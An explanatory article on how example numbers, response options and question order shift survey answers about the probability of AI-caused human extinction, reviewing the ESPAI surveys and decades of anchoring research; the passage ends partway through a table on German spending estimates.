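# How example numbers, response scales and question order affect stated probabilities of AI catastrophe

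## The survey questions and the three effects

Surveys of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, forecasters and the general public often include a question about how likely AI is to cause human extinction or something about as bad. The answers are usually summarized as a single figure, such as a median of 5%, but that figure depends partly on the questionnaire. In an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods, college graduates put the chance of human extinction at 5% when asked a plain question. Other graduates, who first read the odds of rare events unrelated to AI, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X", put it at about 1 in 15 million.

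An example number, the response options and earlier questions can each shift people's answers in this way.

### What the surveys ask

Many of the figures in circulation come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research organisation AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 among researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In 2023, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 of them, and 2,778 replied. The extinction question comes near the end of the survey and has three versions. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the wording of each. All three begin "What probability do you put on" and name the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differ in the cause and the time allowed.

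| Version | Cause (before the outcome) | Time limit (after the outcome) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "future AI advances causing" | none |
| 2 | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" | none |
| 3 | "future AI advances causing" | "within the next 100 years" |

Loss of control is one of several ways AI could cause the outcome, and the next hundred years are only part of the future, so a consistent person could not give version 2 or version 3 a higher probability than version 1. But each respondent saw only one version and could not compare them. About half got version 1, and about a quarter got each of the others.

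Respondents can enter any number as their answer. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), the paper on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that they read "<20" as 20, for example, and discarded two extinction answers that were below 0 or above 100.

Every respondent also gets the long-run impact question, which AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) prints in full. Respondents must assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist one day, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The question then asks how good or bad they think its overall effect on humanity will be in the long run. Respondents divide 100% among five outcomes. The best is "extremely good", with rapidly growing human flourishing as the example, and the worst is "extremely bad", with human extinction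 as the example. Between them are "on balance good", "more or less neutral" and "on balance bad".

Extinction is only an example here, so respondents may also count lesser disasters as "extremely bad". AI Impacts added the first two versions of the extinction question in 2022 to check how much this mattered. The fixed total also affects answers, because a respondent who raises one share has to lower another. Someone with no view who split the 100% evenly would put 20% on "extremely bad".

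### Anchors, response options and question order

An anchor is a number that respondents see or produce before answering and that their answer then moves towards. Suppose engineers have to estimate the chance that an old bridge will fail within fifty years. Half of them read the instruction "write a percentage, for example 1%", and the other half read "for example 21%". If the first half gives a median of 4% and the second a median of 10%, the example has shifted the answers. The anchoring index measures this effect by dividing the difference between the two medians by the difference between the two anchors, which here gives (10 − 4) / (21 − 1) = 0.3. An index of 0 means that the anchors had no influence, and an index of 1 means that the medians differed by as much as the anchors did. An anchor can also be a reference event, which is an event of known probability, such as death by lightning,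 that the questionnaire gives as an example.

Response options are the answers a question offers, including the range they span and how finely they divide it. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely but possible might choose the second box on a form with the options "under 1%", "1–5%", "5–10%", "10–20%" and "over 20%". On another form, the options are "under 20%", "20–40%" and so on up to "over 80%". If the same person chooses by position, they will pick the second box again and report 20–40% instead of 1–5%, even though their opinion hasn't changed.

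A question-order effect is a change in the answers to one question caused by what came before it. Suppose a survey asks whether AI will help doctors cure cancer, then asks about extinction. With medicine fresh in mind, respondents might put the probability of extinction at 3%, while people who saw the extinction question first put it at 6%. This shift towards the hopeful tone of the earlier question is called assimilation. Answers can also shift away from what came before, which is called contrast. For example, after ten questions on deepfakes and biased hiring software, extinction may seem far-fetched, and respondents may give it a lower probability.

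Real questionnaires mix these effects. The numbers in answer boxes can act as anchors, and respondents may carry a probability they gave for an earlier question into a later answer. Only an experiment that changes one feature at a time can separate these effects.

### Why extinction probabilities are easy to move

A person guessing the chance of rain can think back over many days. Yudkowsky (2008) pointed out in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* that people have no such record for extinction, and he took this as a reason to expect them to underestimate the risk. Grace and colleagues add that there is no established method for making such judgements well.

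Few respondents seem to have a probability in mind before they are asked for one. When AI Impacts asked how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, 10.3% chose the top answer, "a great deal". Still, 1,113 people chose either that or "a lot", which the survey described as enough thought to have their own views, though people can have views on a subject without having a probability for it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a separate survey of AI experts, found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety.

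The range of possible answers is also wide. A chance of 10% is a million times larger than a chance of one in ten million, and a respondent with no record to go on has little basis for ruling out either. In whole percentages, any chance under 1% has to be entered as 0 or 1. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methodology (2025), Katja Grace, who has led all four ESPAI surveys, considers whether people might write 5% when they mean something like 0.0001%. She thinks it unlikely, because someone with so small a figure in mind who felt bound to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, and those answers could hardly all be failed attempts to express tiny numbers. This is a good reply to the idea that people round badly. It is weaker against anchoring, where the respondent has no tiny figure in mind to begin with and forms an estimate on the spot, influenced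 in part by the 0 to 100 scale.

The wide range also complicates the anchoring index, because the result depends on whether differences are measured in percentage points or powers of ten. If the anchors are 10% and 0.001% and the median answers are 1% and 0.01%, the index in percentage points is about 0.1, which looks weak. In powers of ten, the anchors are four apart and the medians two, so the index is 0.5.

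Yudkowsky warned about this in his chapter, eight years before the first ESPAI. He imagines an expert on Substance P, a fictional explosive that a strong enough radio signal will set off. The expert guesses that it would take 4,000 terawatts and then, when asked for limits, gives 500 and 80,000. Yudkowsky objects to asking for the best guess before the limits. People adjust outwards from their first guess and stop once the figure seems improbable, so the limits end up too close together. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, an early landmark in estimating accident probabilities, used the same procedure.

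Yudkowsky's warning extended beyond numbers. Psychologists had found that almost any information can influence a judgement, an effect they call contamination, and he suspected that films such as *Terminator* influence beliefs about AI in this way. He reasoned that if a briefly shown number shifts an estimate, a whole film should shift it more. This was an argument by analogy. In the anchoring experiments he cites, people estimated such things as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations, and he had no measurement of how far a questionnaire would move a probability of extinction.

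### Median and mean

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted from lowest to highest. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people. If five respondents say 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 80%, the median is 5% and the mean is 19.6%. If the last respondent had said 20% instead of 80%, the mean would be 7.6%, but the median would still be 5%.

The gap between the median and the mean is larger for version 1 of the extinction question. The 1,321 researchers who answered it in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) compared their answers with those of 241 language models and found that the middle 90% of the researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%. About one researcher in twenty therefore said 70% or more, and those answers account for at least 3.5 percentage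 points of the mean.

A median of 5% means that the researcher in the middle sees a 5% chance of extinction. AI Impacts warns against misreading it as 5% of researchers expecting extinction. The median also doesn't show how the answers cluster. Grace and colleagues report that 47% of the people who got version 1 gave at least 10%. Since half or more gave 5% or less, at most about 3% can have answered anything in between. People favour round numbers, so the median moves in jumps. If about 3% of respondents had written 10% instead of 5%, the median could have doubled, while the mean would have risen by about 0.15 percentage points.

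Very small probabilities have little effect on either figure if they come from people who would otherwise have answered 0% or 1%. An example value can lower the median to one in millions only if it changes the answers of people who would otherwise have said 5%, 10% or more.

### Random assignment and comparisons between surveys

Randomly assigning researchers to different versions of a question makes the groups roughly similar in how worried they are, and in age, expertise, country and any unmeasured traits. If their answers then differ by more than chance can explain, the difference must come from the version of the question. Chance differences tend to be smaller in larger groups, which is one reason the size of the 2023 survey is useful here.

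When a form both adds examples of rare events and switches from percentages to "1 in X", the method can measure only the joint effect of the two changes. It also can't show which wording brings people closer to the truth, even when it proves that wording affects their answers. AI Impacts makes this second point about the very low answers that followed the lightning example.

Two separate surveys offer no such guarantee, even when their questions look almost the same. In March 2026, Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, surveyed the audience at a public talk by Soares about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the survey used the wording of version 1 but had respondents choose one of seven ranges, from "Under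 5%" to "Above 95%", instead of entering a number. Before the talk, the median answer among the 89 people who completed both rounds of the survey was in the 40–60% range, whereas the AI researchers' median had been 5%.

The boxes may explain part of that tenfold gap, but the data cannot show how much. The lowest box was labelled "very unlikely or impossible", the researchers' typical answer fell on the border between the two lowest boxes, and the middle box was "roughly a coin flip". But the audience had also chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. They read an extra sentence telling them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and they answered more than two years later, after a good deal of progress in AI. Kestin and Soares list these explanations themselves. To isolate the effect of the boxes, they would have had to give a randomly chosen half of the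 audience an empty field instead.

Their second round came straight after the event, and the median rose to the 60–80% box. The same people answered the same question both times, so differences between populations can't explain the rise. It could reflect the hour of talk and discussion, the memory of answering the question before, and perhaps some pressure to agree with the speaker. Without a comparison group that skipped the talk, nobody can say how much each contributed.

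## Explanations of why numbers and earlier questions move answers

Psychologists disagree about why a number on a form changes the estimate that follows it, and their explanations have different consequences for a survey. Suppose a respondent reads a tiny example number and then writes 0.05% for the chance of extinction. The example may have made extinction seem less likely to them, or it may have changed only the figure they use to express the same belief.

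### Adjustment that stops too soon

The oldest explanation, from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), is that people start from an initial value and usually adjust it too little. The question may supply that value, or people may have partly worked it out themselves. Epley and Gilovich later turned this into a step-by-step model, which Röseler, Incerti and colleagues describe as a loop in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (2025). The respondent checks whether the current value seems plausible, moves it if it doesn't, and repeats this until one does.

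Someone who finds any probability of extinction between 1% and 20% plausible would move up from an example of 0.01% and stop at about 1%, but would come down from a starting point of 50% and stop at about 20%. Tversky and Kahneman considered even odds a natural starting point for judging how likely something is, so people may start from 50% even when the form gives no example. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) adds that people avoid adjustments that feel extreme, as going from 50% to one in a million surely would.

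A respondent can also start from the probability of one part of the event and adjust too little. If extinction requires four steps, each with a 50% chance once the previous ones have happened, its probability is about 6%, so someone who starts from 50% will estimate too high. The error runs the other way if there are ten independent routes to extinction with a 1% chance each, because the total is nearly 10% and the respondent starts from 1%. Tversky and Kahneman therefore expected people to underestimate the chance of failure in complex systems such as nuclear reactors, which can fail if any essential component does.

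The model fits best when people think of the starting value themselves. To estimate the freezing point of vodka, for instance, they may start with water's 0°C, which they know is too high, and work down. In Epley and Gilovich's *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001), participants described adjusting from a starting value only when they had come up with it themselves. Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, pointed out that a supplied number also moves estimates when it is plausible. Under the model, respondents should accept such a number at the first check and repeat it as their answer.

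Simmons and colleagues (2010), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, argued that people adjust from supplied numbers too, but that the adjustment is harder to detect when they are unsure which direction to go. Most people estimating extinction risk can't tell whether the true figure lies above or below the example, so trying harder may not move their answers further from it in any consistent direction.

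Röseler and colleagues tested another consequence of the loop. If each step takes time, people in a hurry should complete fewer steps and stay closer to the anchor. Four experiments with 898 participants showed no such effect. But in two of them the anchoring effect itself vanished, so there was little for time pressure to increase. In a third, people with a two-minute limit finished in about half the time the others took but reported feeling hardly any more rushed. FORRT, an organisation that tracks replications, also lists two attempts to repeat Epley and Gilovich's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006), a study of why adjustment stops too soon. One failed and the other had mixed results. Röseler and colleagues want to discard the current version of the model, though they still think some form of adjustment is the most promising explanation.

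### Recalling evidence that fits the anchor

Strack and Mussweiler proposed that an anchor influences which facts come to mind. In the usual laboratory procedure, people first decide whether a quantity is higher or lower than some number, the anchor, and then give their own estimate. In their account, people make the comparison by considering whether the number might be right and searching their memory for evidence that it is. That evidence is still easy to recall when they make their estimate, so they rely on it more than they otherwise would.

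Someone asked whether the risk of extinction from AI is above or below 30% might think of rapid technical progress and warnings from well-known scientists. If the question used 0.001% instead, the same person might think of past predictions of doom that came to nothing. They would hold the same beliefs in both cases but base their answer on different ones.

On this account, people with a definite figure in mind should be immune to the anchor, because they can compare it with their figure directly. The prediction is less clear for experts who know many arguments but have no figure. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, in *Anchoring effect*, cite an experiment in which people with more information about the subject showed more anchoring, presumably because they had more to select from. But *50 Years of Anchoring*, the preprint of the large meta-analysis *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, associates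 greater knowledge with weaker effects.

Selective recall explains one finding better than the simpler idea that a number stays in mind and influences the next answer. Strack and Mussweiler asked 32 students whether a building's height or length was above or below a given number. The number affected estimates of the same dimension much more than estimates of a different one. If it had simply stayed in mind, it should have affected both equally.

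More direct evidence came from word recognition. Mussweiler and Strack had people compare the average price of a German car with a high or a low figure. People were quicker to recognise words such as "Mercedes" after the high figure and words such as "VW" after the low one. However, FORRT's page on *The use of category and exemplar knowledge*, the paper that reported this experiment, lists one replication attempt, which failed. Röseler and colleagues consider the account falsified. Others still defend a mixture of explanations, as in *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring*. The failed replication undermines the recall step, which distinguishes this account from the others, but it is not evidence against the anchoring effect itself.

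### A changed sense of large and small numbers

Frederick and Mochon proposed in 2012 that an anchor can change how people use the scale without changing their beliefs. They called this scale distortion. After people think about a small number, larger numbers on the same scale seem larger than before, so people choose a lower number to express the same impression.

A respondent might feel that extinction is unlikely but worth worrying about. If they have just read about a one-in-ten-million chance, 1% looks large, and 0.01% seems enough to express that feeling. If they have just seen an example of 40%, they might write 5% to express the same feeling.

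Because the distortion is in the scale, the anchor doesn't have to concern the object being estimated. *Anchoring without scale distortion* (Bahník, 2021) describes experiments in which estimating a raccoon's weight influenced a later estimate of a giraffe's weight, but estimating a tricycle's weight did not. This suggests that the two objects have to belong to similar categories. An earlier question about another catastrophe could therefore influence the extinction answer even if respondents saw no connection between the two risks.

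Bahník reasoned that such a distortion should fade once people have used the scale for something else. In his experiment, 512 people in Prague compared thirteen objects with random numbers of metres before estimating the size of any of them. Twelve other questions in metres came between each comparison and the matching estimate. The original anchors still strongly affected the estimates, while the number people had dealt with immediately before had little effect. This counts against scale distortion as the main cause of ordinary anchoring. Bahník thinks it may still explain why one estimate influences the next, as with the raccoon and the giraffe. In a long questionnaire, that could happen many times.

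### Inferring what the researchers mean

In conversation, people expect speakers to say what is relevant and to give as much information as the listener needs and no more. The philosopher Paul Grice described these expectations in 1975. The psychologist Norbert Schwarz applied Grice's ideas to questionnaires, where respondents can't ask what a question means and have to look for clues on the form.

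An example number is one such clue. Respondents may assume that the researchers know the subject and chose a realistic value, and so answer close to it. Response options can work the same way, since respondents who pick a box by its position may be assuming that the middle one is typical. The clue can also change what respondents think the question is about. "Human extinction" may sound like a freak accident in the coming year when it appears next to the odds of death by lightning, while boxes running up to "over 80%" suggest something that could well happen over the long run.

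A person who knows little can sensibly treat a number in the question as a hint from an expert and learn from it. But the researchers may not have meant the number as a hint.

### Where the accounts disagree

Using an example number that respondents know is random would separate the inference explanation from the others. Changing the format between the example and the answer would help isolate scale distortion. As the table shows, neither test alone would distinguish all the explanations.

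| Account | Effect of an example known to be random | Effect of a "1 in X" example on an answer in percent | Respondent's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient adjustment | Remains | Remains if respondents convert the number | Same range of plausible values, but the answer comes from one end |
| Selective recall | Remains if respondents compare it with the risk | Remains | Changes, at least for a while |
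| Scale distortion | Remains | Weak or absent | Stays the same |
| Inference from the question | Little or none | Remains | Changes if they take the number as evidence, but may stay the same if they reinterpret the question |

The evidence on random numbers is mixed. Bahník's participants watched a kind of slot machine produce each anchor, yet their estimates were about 234 metres higher for an anchor of 1,000, the top of the range, than for an anchor of 1, the bottom. Even anchors too absurd to be taken as hints have worked, such as an age of 140 for Gandhi. Mussweiler and colleagues conclude that treating an anchor as a hint may contribute to anchoring in everyday settings but isn't necessary for it. But *50 Years of Anchoring* found smaller or no effects for random anchors across the literature. The experiments it compared may also differ in other ways, but the result fits the idea that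 anchors have a larger effect when they seem relevant. The examples in a risk survey aren't random, so respondents have good reason to treat them as hints.

Bahník reports that anchors usually don't carry over to a different scale, as scale distortion implies, but there are exceptions. Bahník cites Harris and Speekenbrink's *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring* (2016) for one.

Scale distortion would make the answers the worst evidence of belief. Two groups could agree entirely about how AI compares with nuclear war or a pandemic and still report probabilities a thousand times apart because they used the numbers differently. With selective recall, the answer at least reflects what the person thinks at that moment, though recalling other material might have led to a different answer. With insufficient adjustment, the answer is a value the person finds plausible, and comparing groups given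 low and high anchors roughly shows how wide the plausible range is. Inference creates a different problem for surveys of experts, because respondents who take cues from the form partly repeat what the researchers seem to believe.

### Effects of earlier questions

An earlier question can influence a later answer even if the question contains no numbers. Assimilation requires little more than remembering the earlier question. A respondent who has described how AI could help design a virus can easily recall that scenario when asked about extinction, and may give a higher probability as a result.

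Contrast occurs when people treat the earlier material as separate from what they are judging. They may exclude it from the judgment or use it as a standard of comparison. Strack and Mussweiler produced contrast by asking about the winter temperature in Antarctica and then in Hawaii. A higher anchor for Antarctica led to lower estimates for Hawaii. They also describe research in which recalling a happy event raised people's satisfaction with life if the event was recent and lowered it if the event was long past. Presumably a recent event still feels like part of the present, while a distant one makes the present seem dull by comparison.

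Brewer and Chapman (2003), in *Contrast Effects in Judgments of Health Hazards*, say that the usual models of contrast depend on how people categorise the two things being compared, and give little weight to what comes to mind and whether it is relevant. Asking about nuclear war first could therefore raise or lower the stated probability of AI catastrophe. It may rise among respondents who see both as technologies out of control, and fall among those who see nuclear war as a real danger and AI as a speculative one.

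People also want their answers to be consistent. Someone who has put a 10% chance on AI killing at least a tenth of humanity can't then put 15% on AI causing human extinction without contradicting themselves. If they would have said 15% without the earlier question, they have to revise one of the figures, and if the form doesn't let them go back, they can only change the later one. This effect depends on respondents noticing the connection, and it may make their answers more coherent.

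When a general question follows a specific one, people sometimes leave out of the general answer what they have just reported, following Grice's principle that one shouldn't give the same information twice. This part-whole rule can counteract the tendency to answer consistently. In the usual example, a question about marriage comes before one about life as a whole, and some respondents take the second to mean life apart from marriage.

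Suppose a person thinks there is a 3% chance of extinction through deliberate misuse of AI and a 2% chance through loss of control, with no overlap. If the survey asks only about AI extinction in general, they say 5%. If it asks about misuse first, they say 3%, and may then read the general question as "and apart from that?" and answer 2%. Taken literally, these answers contradict each other, because AI extinction from any cause can't be less likely than AI extinction from misuse. A respondent trying to be consistent would have answered at least 3% to the general question. The "apart from that" reading should not arise if the general question comes first, or if its wording tells people to include the risk they have already reported.

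Some researchers have tried to model order effects with formulas from quantum mechanics, without suggesting that the brain is a quantum system. *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci, 2016) sets out the simplest version, in which an arrow represents a person's beliefs and each possible answer is a direction. The chance of an answer is the squared cosine of the angle between the arrow and that answer's direction. Once the person has answered, the arrow points in the direction of their answer, so they are in a different state when they reach the next question.

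For example, let "yes" to question A lie 30 degrees from the arrow and "yes" to question B lie 60 degrees from it on the same side. If B comes first, the chance of a yes to B is cos² 60°, or 25%. If A comes first, the person has a 75% chance of saying yes to A, which puts the arrow 30 degrees from "yes" to B. A no to A puts it 60 degrees from "yes" to B. The chance of a yes to B is then 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5%.

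This version also predicts that people who first say yes to A will then say yes to B at the same rate as people who first say yes to B will then say yes to A. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues found that most existing data sets violated this and related conditions. More elaborate versions don't have to meet these conditions, but Blutner and beim Graben (2014), in *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition*, warn that extra parameters can make a model fit the data without explaining it.

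### Measuring the effect for very small probabilities

In 1995, Jacowitz and Kahneman introduced the anchoring index, which is the difference between the two groups' median answers divided by the difference between their anchors. A negative index means contrast, where the group with the higher anchor gave the lower answers. To find out which anchor moved the answers, researchers also need a group that saw no anchor. If the medians are 5% after a high anchor, 0.05% after a low one and 5% with none, only the low anchor moved the median.

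The formula uses subtraction, which works well for estimates of a building's height but badly for probabilities that differ by powers of ten. A drop from 5% to 0.05% is 4.95 percentage points, the same as a drop from 50% to 45.05%. But the first drop makes the estimated probability of extinction a hundred times smaller. With eight billion people alive, it lowers the expected number of deaths from 400 million to 4 million.

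Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so that each factor of ten counts equally:

logarithmic index = log(median after high anchor / median after low anchor) / log(high anchor / low anchor)

If examples of 20% and 0.2% lead to medians of 5% and 0.05%, the answers have moved in proportion to the examples. Both pairs differ by a factor of 100, so the logarithmic index is 1.

The logarithmic form of the index is undefined if either median is zero, because zero has no logarithm. It is also insensitive near the top of the scale, where a move from 99% to 99.99% hardly changes the probability of extinction but makes survival a hundred times less likely. For answers that high, researchers can instead use the logarithm of the odds, which are the probability of extinction divided by the probability of survival. This makes little difference for low answers. Between 5% and 0.05%, the odds change by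 a factor of about 105, while the probability changes by a factor of 100.

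## Experiments on anchoring, response scales and question order in other subjects

Psychologists have measured these effects mostly with questions about prices, distances, politics and daily habits. Researchers can often look up the true answers, so they can measure both how far a number on the form moved people's answers and whether it made them more accurate.

### Anchors in general-knowledge questions

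In an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got 10 and 45% in the group that got 65. The anchoring index, which is the difference between the medians divided by the difference between the anchors, is therefore 20/55, or 0.36. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

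In another of their experiments, which supplied no anchor, high school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 512 among students who saw the numbers in ascending order, starting 1 × 2 × 3, and more than four times as high, 2,250, among those who saw them in descending order, starting 8 × 7 × 6. The students had presumably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed the rest from there. Both medians were far below the correct answer, 40,320.

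Tversky and Kahneman also reported a study by Maya Bar-Hillel in which people chose between bets with known probabilities. One bet was on drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. Another was on drawing red seven times in a row, with replacement, from a bag that was 90% red, which has a 48% chance. A third was on drawing red at least once in seven tries, with replacement, from a bag that was 10% red, which has a 52% chance. Most people preferred the second bet to the first and the first to the third, choosing the less likely event each time. This fits the idea that they started from 90% or 10% and adjusted too little. Because the probabilities in each pair differed by only two percentage points, the choices show the direction of the error but reveal little about its size.

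In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, Jacowitz and Kahneman added a group that estimated 15 quantities without seeing anchors. They set the low and high anchors for everyone else at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's estimates. The group's median estimate for the length of the Mississippi was 800 miles. The median was 300 miles among students who first compared the river with 70 miles, and 1,500 among those who first compared it with 2,000. The anchoring index, which is the difference between the two anchored groups' medians divided by the difference between the anchors, was 0.62. Across their questions, it ranged from 0 to 0.93.

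These were small experiments with students, 156 of them in the study by Jacowitz and Kahneman. In *Investigating variation in replicability*, a project known as Many Labs, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) repeated 13 psychological findings with 6,344 people in 36 samples, 11 of them outside the United States. For anchoring, they used four of the 15 quantities and put the anchor in a true statement. For example, participants read either that Chicago had more than 200,000 inhabitants or that it had fewer than 5 million, and then estimated its population. The table gives the average answers and the two forms of the index, calculated here from means because the answers are available as means.

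| Quantity | Low and high anchor | Average answers | Index | Logarithmic index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babies born per day in the United States | 100 and 50,000 | 3,200 and 26,700 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Population of Chicago | 200,000 and 5 million | 1.03 million and 3.00 million | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Height of Mount Everest in feet | 2,000 and 45,500 | 11,800 and 34,500 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Miles from San Francisco to New York | 1,500 and 6,000 | 2,850 and 3,990 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

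For the first three quantities, the logarithmic index is about a third. The two anchors for daily births differed by a factor of 500, and the answers differed by a factor of about eight. Estimates of the distance between the two cities, which many Americans know roughly, moved least. A true statement could still mislead people badly. Everest is about 29,000 feet high, but participants who had learned that it was higher than 2,000 feet estimated less than half its actual height on average.

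The effect appeared in laboratories and online, and inside and outside the United States. Its size varied between samples more than that of most other findings, which Klein and colleagues thought might reflect how much people in each place knew about Everest or Chicago. In *The Limits of Direct Replications and the Virtues of Stimulus Sampling*, a commentary on the project, Monin and Oppenheimer urged researchers to test an effect with several items instead of one. The table supports them, since the measured anchoring effect was about half as large for the distance question as for the Everest question.

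### Numbers that people merely see

In all these experiments, people had to pay attention to the anchor, but Critcher and Gilovich reported in 2008 that a number in the background could also influence people's estimates. In one of their studies, people thought a football player was more likely to make a successful tackle when the player's shirt number was 94 than when it was 54.

FORRT's *Incidental environmental anchors* lists two attempts to replicate this finding, both of which failed. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated another of the original studies, in which people estimated sales, and found a difference of 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.30 in the original. The second replication, by Shanks and colleagues in 2020, found no effect of background numbers but a robust effect when people had to consider the number. FORRT's *Seemingly incidental anchoring*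 also lists the Shanks replication as a failed replication of a 2014 study on what people would pay for goods. Attempts to reproduce an effect of numbers flashed on a screen for 33 milliseconds also failed.

Question numbers and page numbers in a survey are therefore unlikely to affect answers. An example printed next to the answer box is more likely to affect them, because respondents read it to find out how to answer.

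The evidence is less clear for numbers that people consider but know to be irrelevant. In 2003, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would buy products such as a bottle of wine at a price set by the last two digits of their own social security number. Students with higher digits then offered to pay much more. A close replication in Sweden gave similar results. Two later experiments set the number by rolling dice in front of the participants and found no such effect. Seeing the roll may have convinced people that the number meant nothing, but they were also selling goods instead of buying them, and either change could explain the different result.

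### Estate agents and judges

Northcraft and Neale's *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987) tested whether professionals resist anchors, which matters for surveys of AI researchers. Estate agents and business students inspected a house for sale in Tucson, Arizona, and received packets of information that were identical except for the asking price. In the first experiment, that price was either $65,900 or $83,900. The agents valued the house at an average of $67,811 after seeing the lower price and $75,190 after seeing the higher one, which gives an anchoring index of 0.41. The students' index was 0.48. The agents were nearly as susceptible as people with no experience, though few of them mentioned the asking price as a main consideration.

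An ideal valuer might take a little notice of an asking price, since it carries some information about the house, but a dice roll carries no information about a crime. In *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack gave German legal professionals the file of a shoplifting case and had them roll a pair of dice loaded to total either 3 or 9. The participants said whether the sentence in months should be higher or lower than their roll, and then chose a sentence. The average was just over five months after a 3 and nearly eight after a 9, an anchoring index of about 0.4.

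Neither experiment has been replicated on the scale of Many Labs, and both used small samples. *Inside the Judicial Mind* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2001) gave American federal magistrate judges a description of a serious injury and asked how much compensation they would award. Some of the judges first had to rule on a motion to dismiss the case, which argued that the damages fell short of $75,000, the legal minimum for that court. The motion clearly had no merit, but those judges awarded about 29% less on average than the judges who had not seen it. This is good evidence that a low figure can reduce experienced judges' awards in a task without dice.

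Studies of professional property valuers had more mixed results. In 1997, Julian Diaz found that an earlier valuation from an anonymous colleague did not sway valuers working in an area they knew, but a companion study with Andrew Hansz found that it did sway valuers working in an unfamiliar area.

Familiarity with the particular quantity may therefore reduce anchoring more than professional training does. Valuers can regularly check their estimates against sale prices in their own area, but a judge never learns the correct sentence for a shoplifter. Familiarity could also explain the weak effect for the distance between San Francisco and New York, and the weaker effects among knowledgeable people in *50 Years of Anchoring*.

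But even close acquaintance with a subject does not always protect people from anchors. *What have I just done?* describes experiments on people's memory of their own recent behaviour, such as how many stairs they had just climbed. Anchors influenced these estimates, and affected judgments about oneself and about other people equally. The participants had been present but presumably had not counted. Already having a figure seems to protect people, and experience supplies one only when it includes counting or feedback.

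### Effects on a whole range of beliefs

In most anchoring experiments, participants give only one number, so the results can't show how the anchor affects the other values they consider possible. *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions* (Holm, Samahita and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 732 Americans, who estimated what a double room in a four-star hotel in central Rome had cost one night. Some gave the average price as a single number. Others drew a histogram showing what share of the rooms fell into each of 16 price bands between $0 and $799. Before estimating, everyone except a control group said whether the average was higher or lower than an anchor, which was $134 for some and $546 for the rest. These were the lowest and highest real prices that night, though the participants didn't know it. Participants could earn up to $5 for an accurate answer.

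Among people who gave a single number, the average was $292 after the low anchor and $481 after the high one, a difference of $189. The averages of the histograms were $339 and $418, a difference of about $80. The anchoring index, calculated from medians, was 0.53 for single numbers and 0.16 for histograms.

Holm and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that drawing a distribution takes more thought than giving a single number and resembles the anchor less. The bands may also have acted as an anchor, pulling answers towards the middle of the range, about $400. The control group, which drew histograms without seeing an anchor, averaged $363, while the true average was $279.50. No group began by giving a single number without an anchor, so the experiment does not show how much the bands contributed.

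The anchors also changed the shape of the histograms. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely the prices were spread, was $151 in the control group, $141 after the low anchor and $134 after the high one. People who had considered an arbitrary number drew a narrower range, as they might have after receiving real information. Without an anchor, the histograms had a longer tail of expensive rooms than of cheap ones. The high anchor almost removed this asymmetry, reducing the average skewness from 0.36 to 0.05. The low anchor raised it to 0.48, but a change of that size could easily be due to chance.

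So in a survey of catastrophic risk, asking for a range as well as a best guess doesn't show how much an anchor has influenced the respondent, because the range can move with the guess and become narrower. In the hotel experiment, the low anchor made people more accurate because they guessed too high without it, but nobody can check which anchor would make estimates of extinction risk more accurate.

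A true and relevant anchor can still distort answers to neighbouring questions. *Anchoring Effects in the Elicitation of Multidimensional Beliefs* (Lergetporer, Rittmannsberger and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 3,942 people representing the German voting-age population. Respondents estimated annual government spending on defence, education, social security, culture and public safety. One randomly chosen group first read that social security cost 227 billion euros, a second that education cost 95 billion, and a third that defence cost 27 billion, while a fourth received no figure.

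The table shows the average estimates for defence and education in billions of euros. A dash marks the figure that the form supplied.

| Figure on the form | Defence (true value 27) | Education (true value 95) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 25 |
| Defence, 27 | – | 16 |
| Education, 95 | 115 | – |
| Social security, 227 | 154 | 84 |

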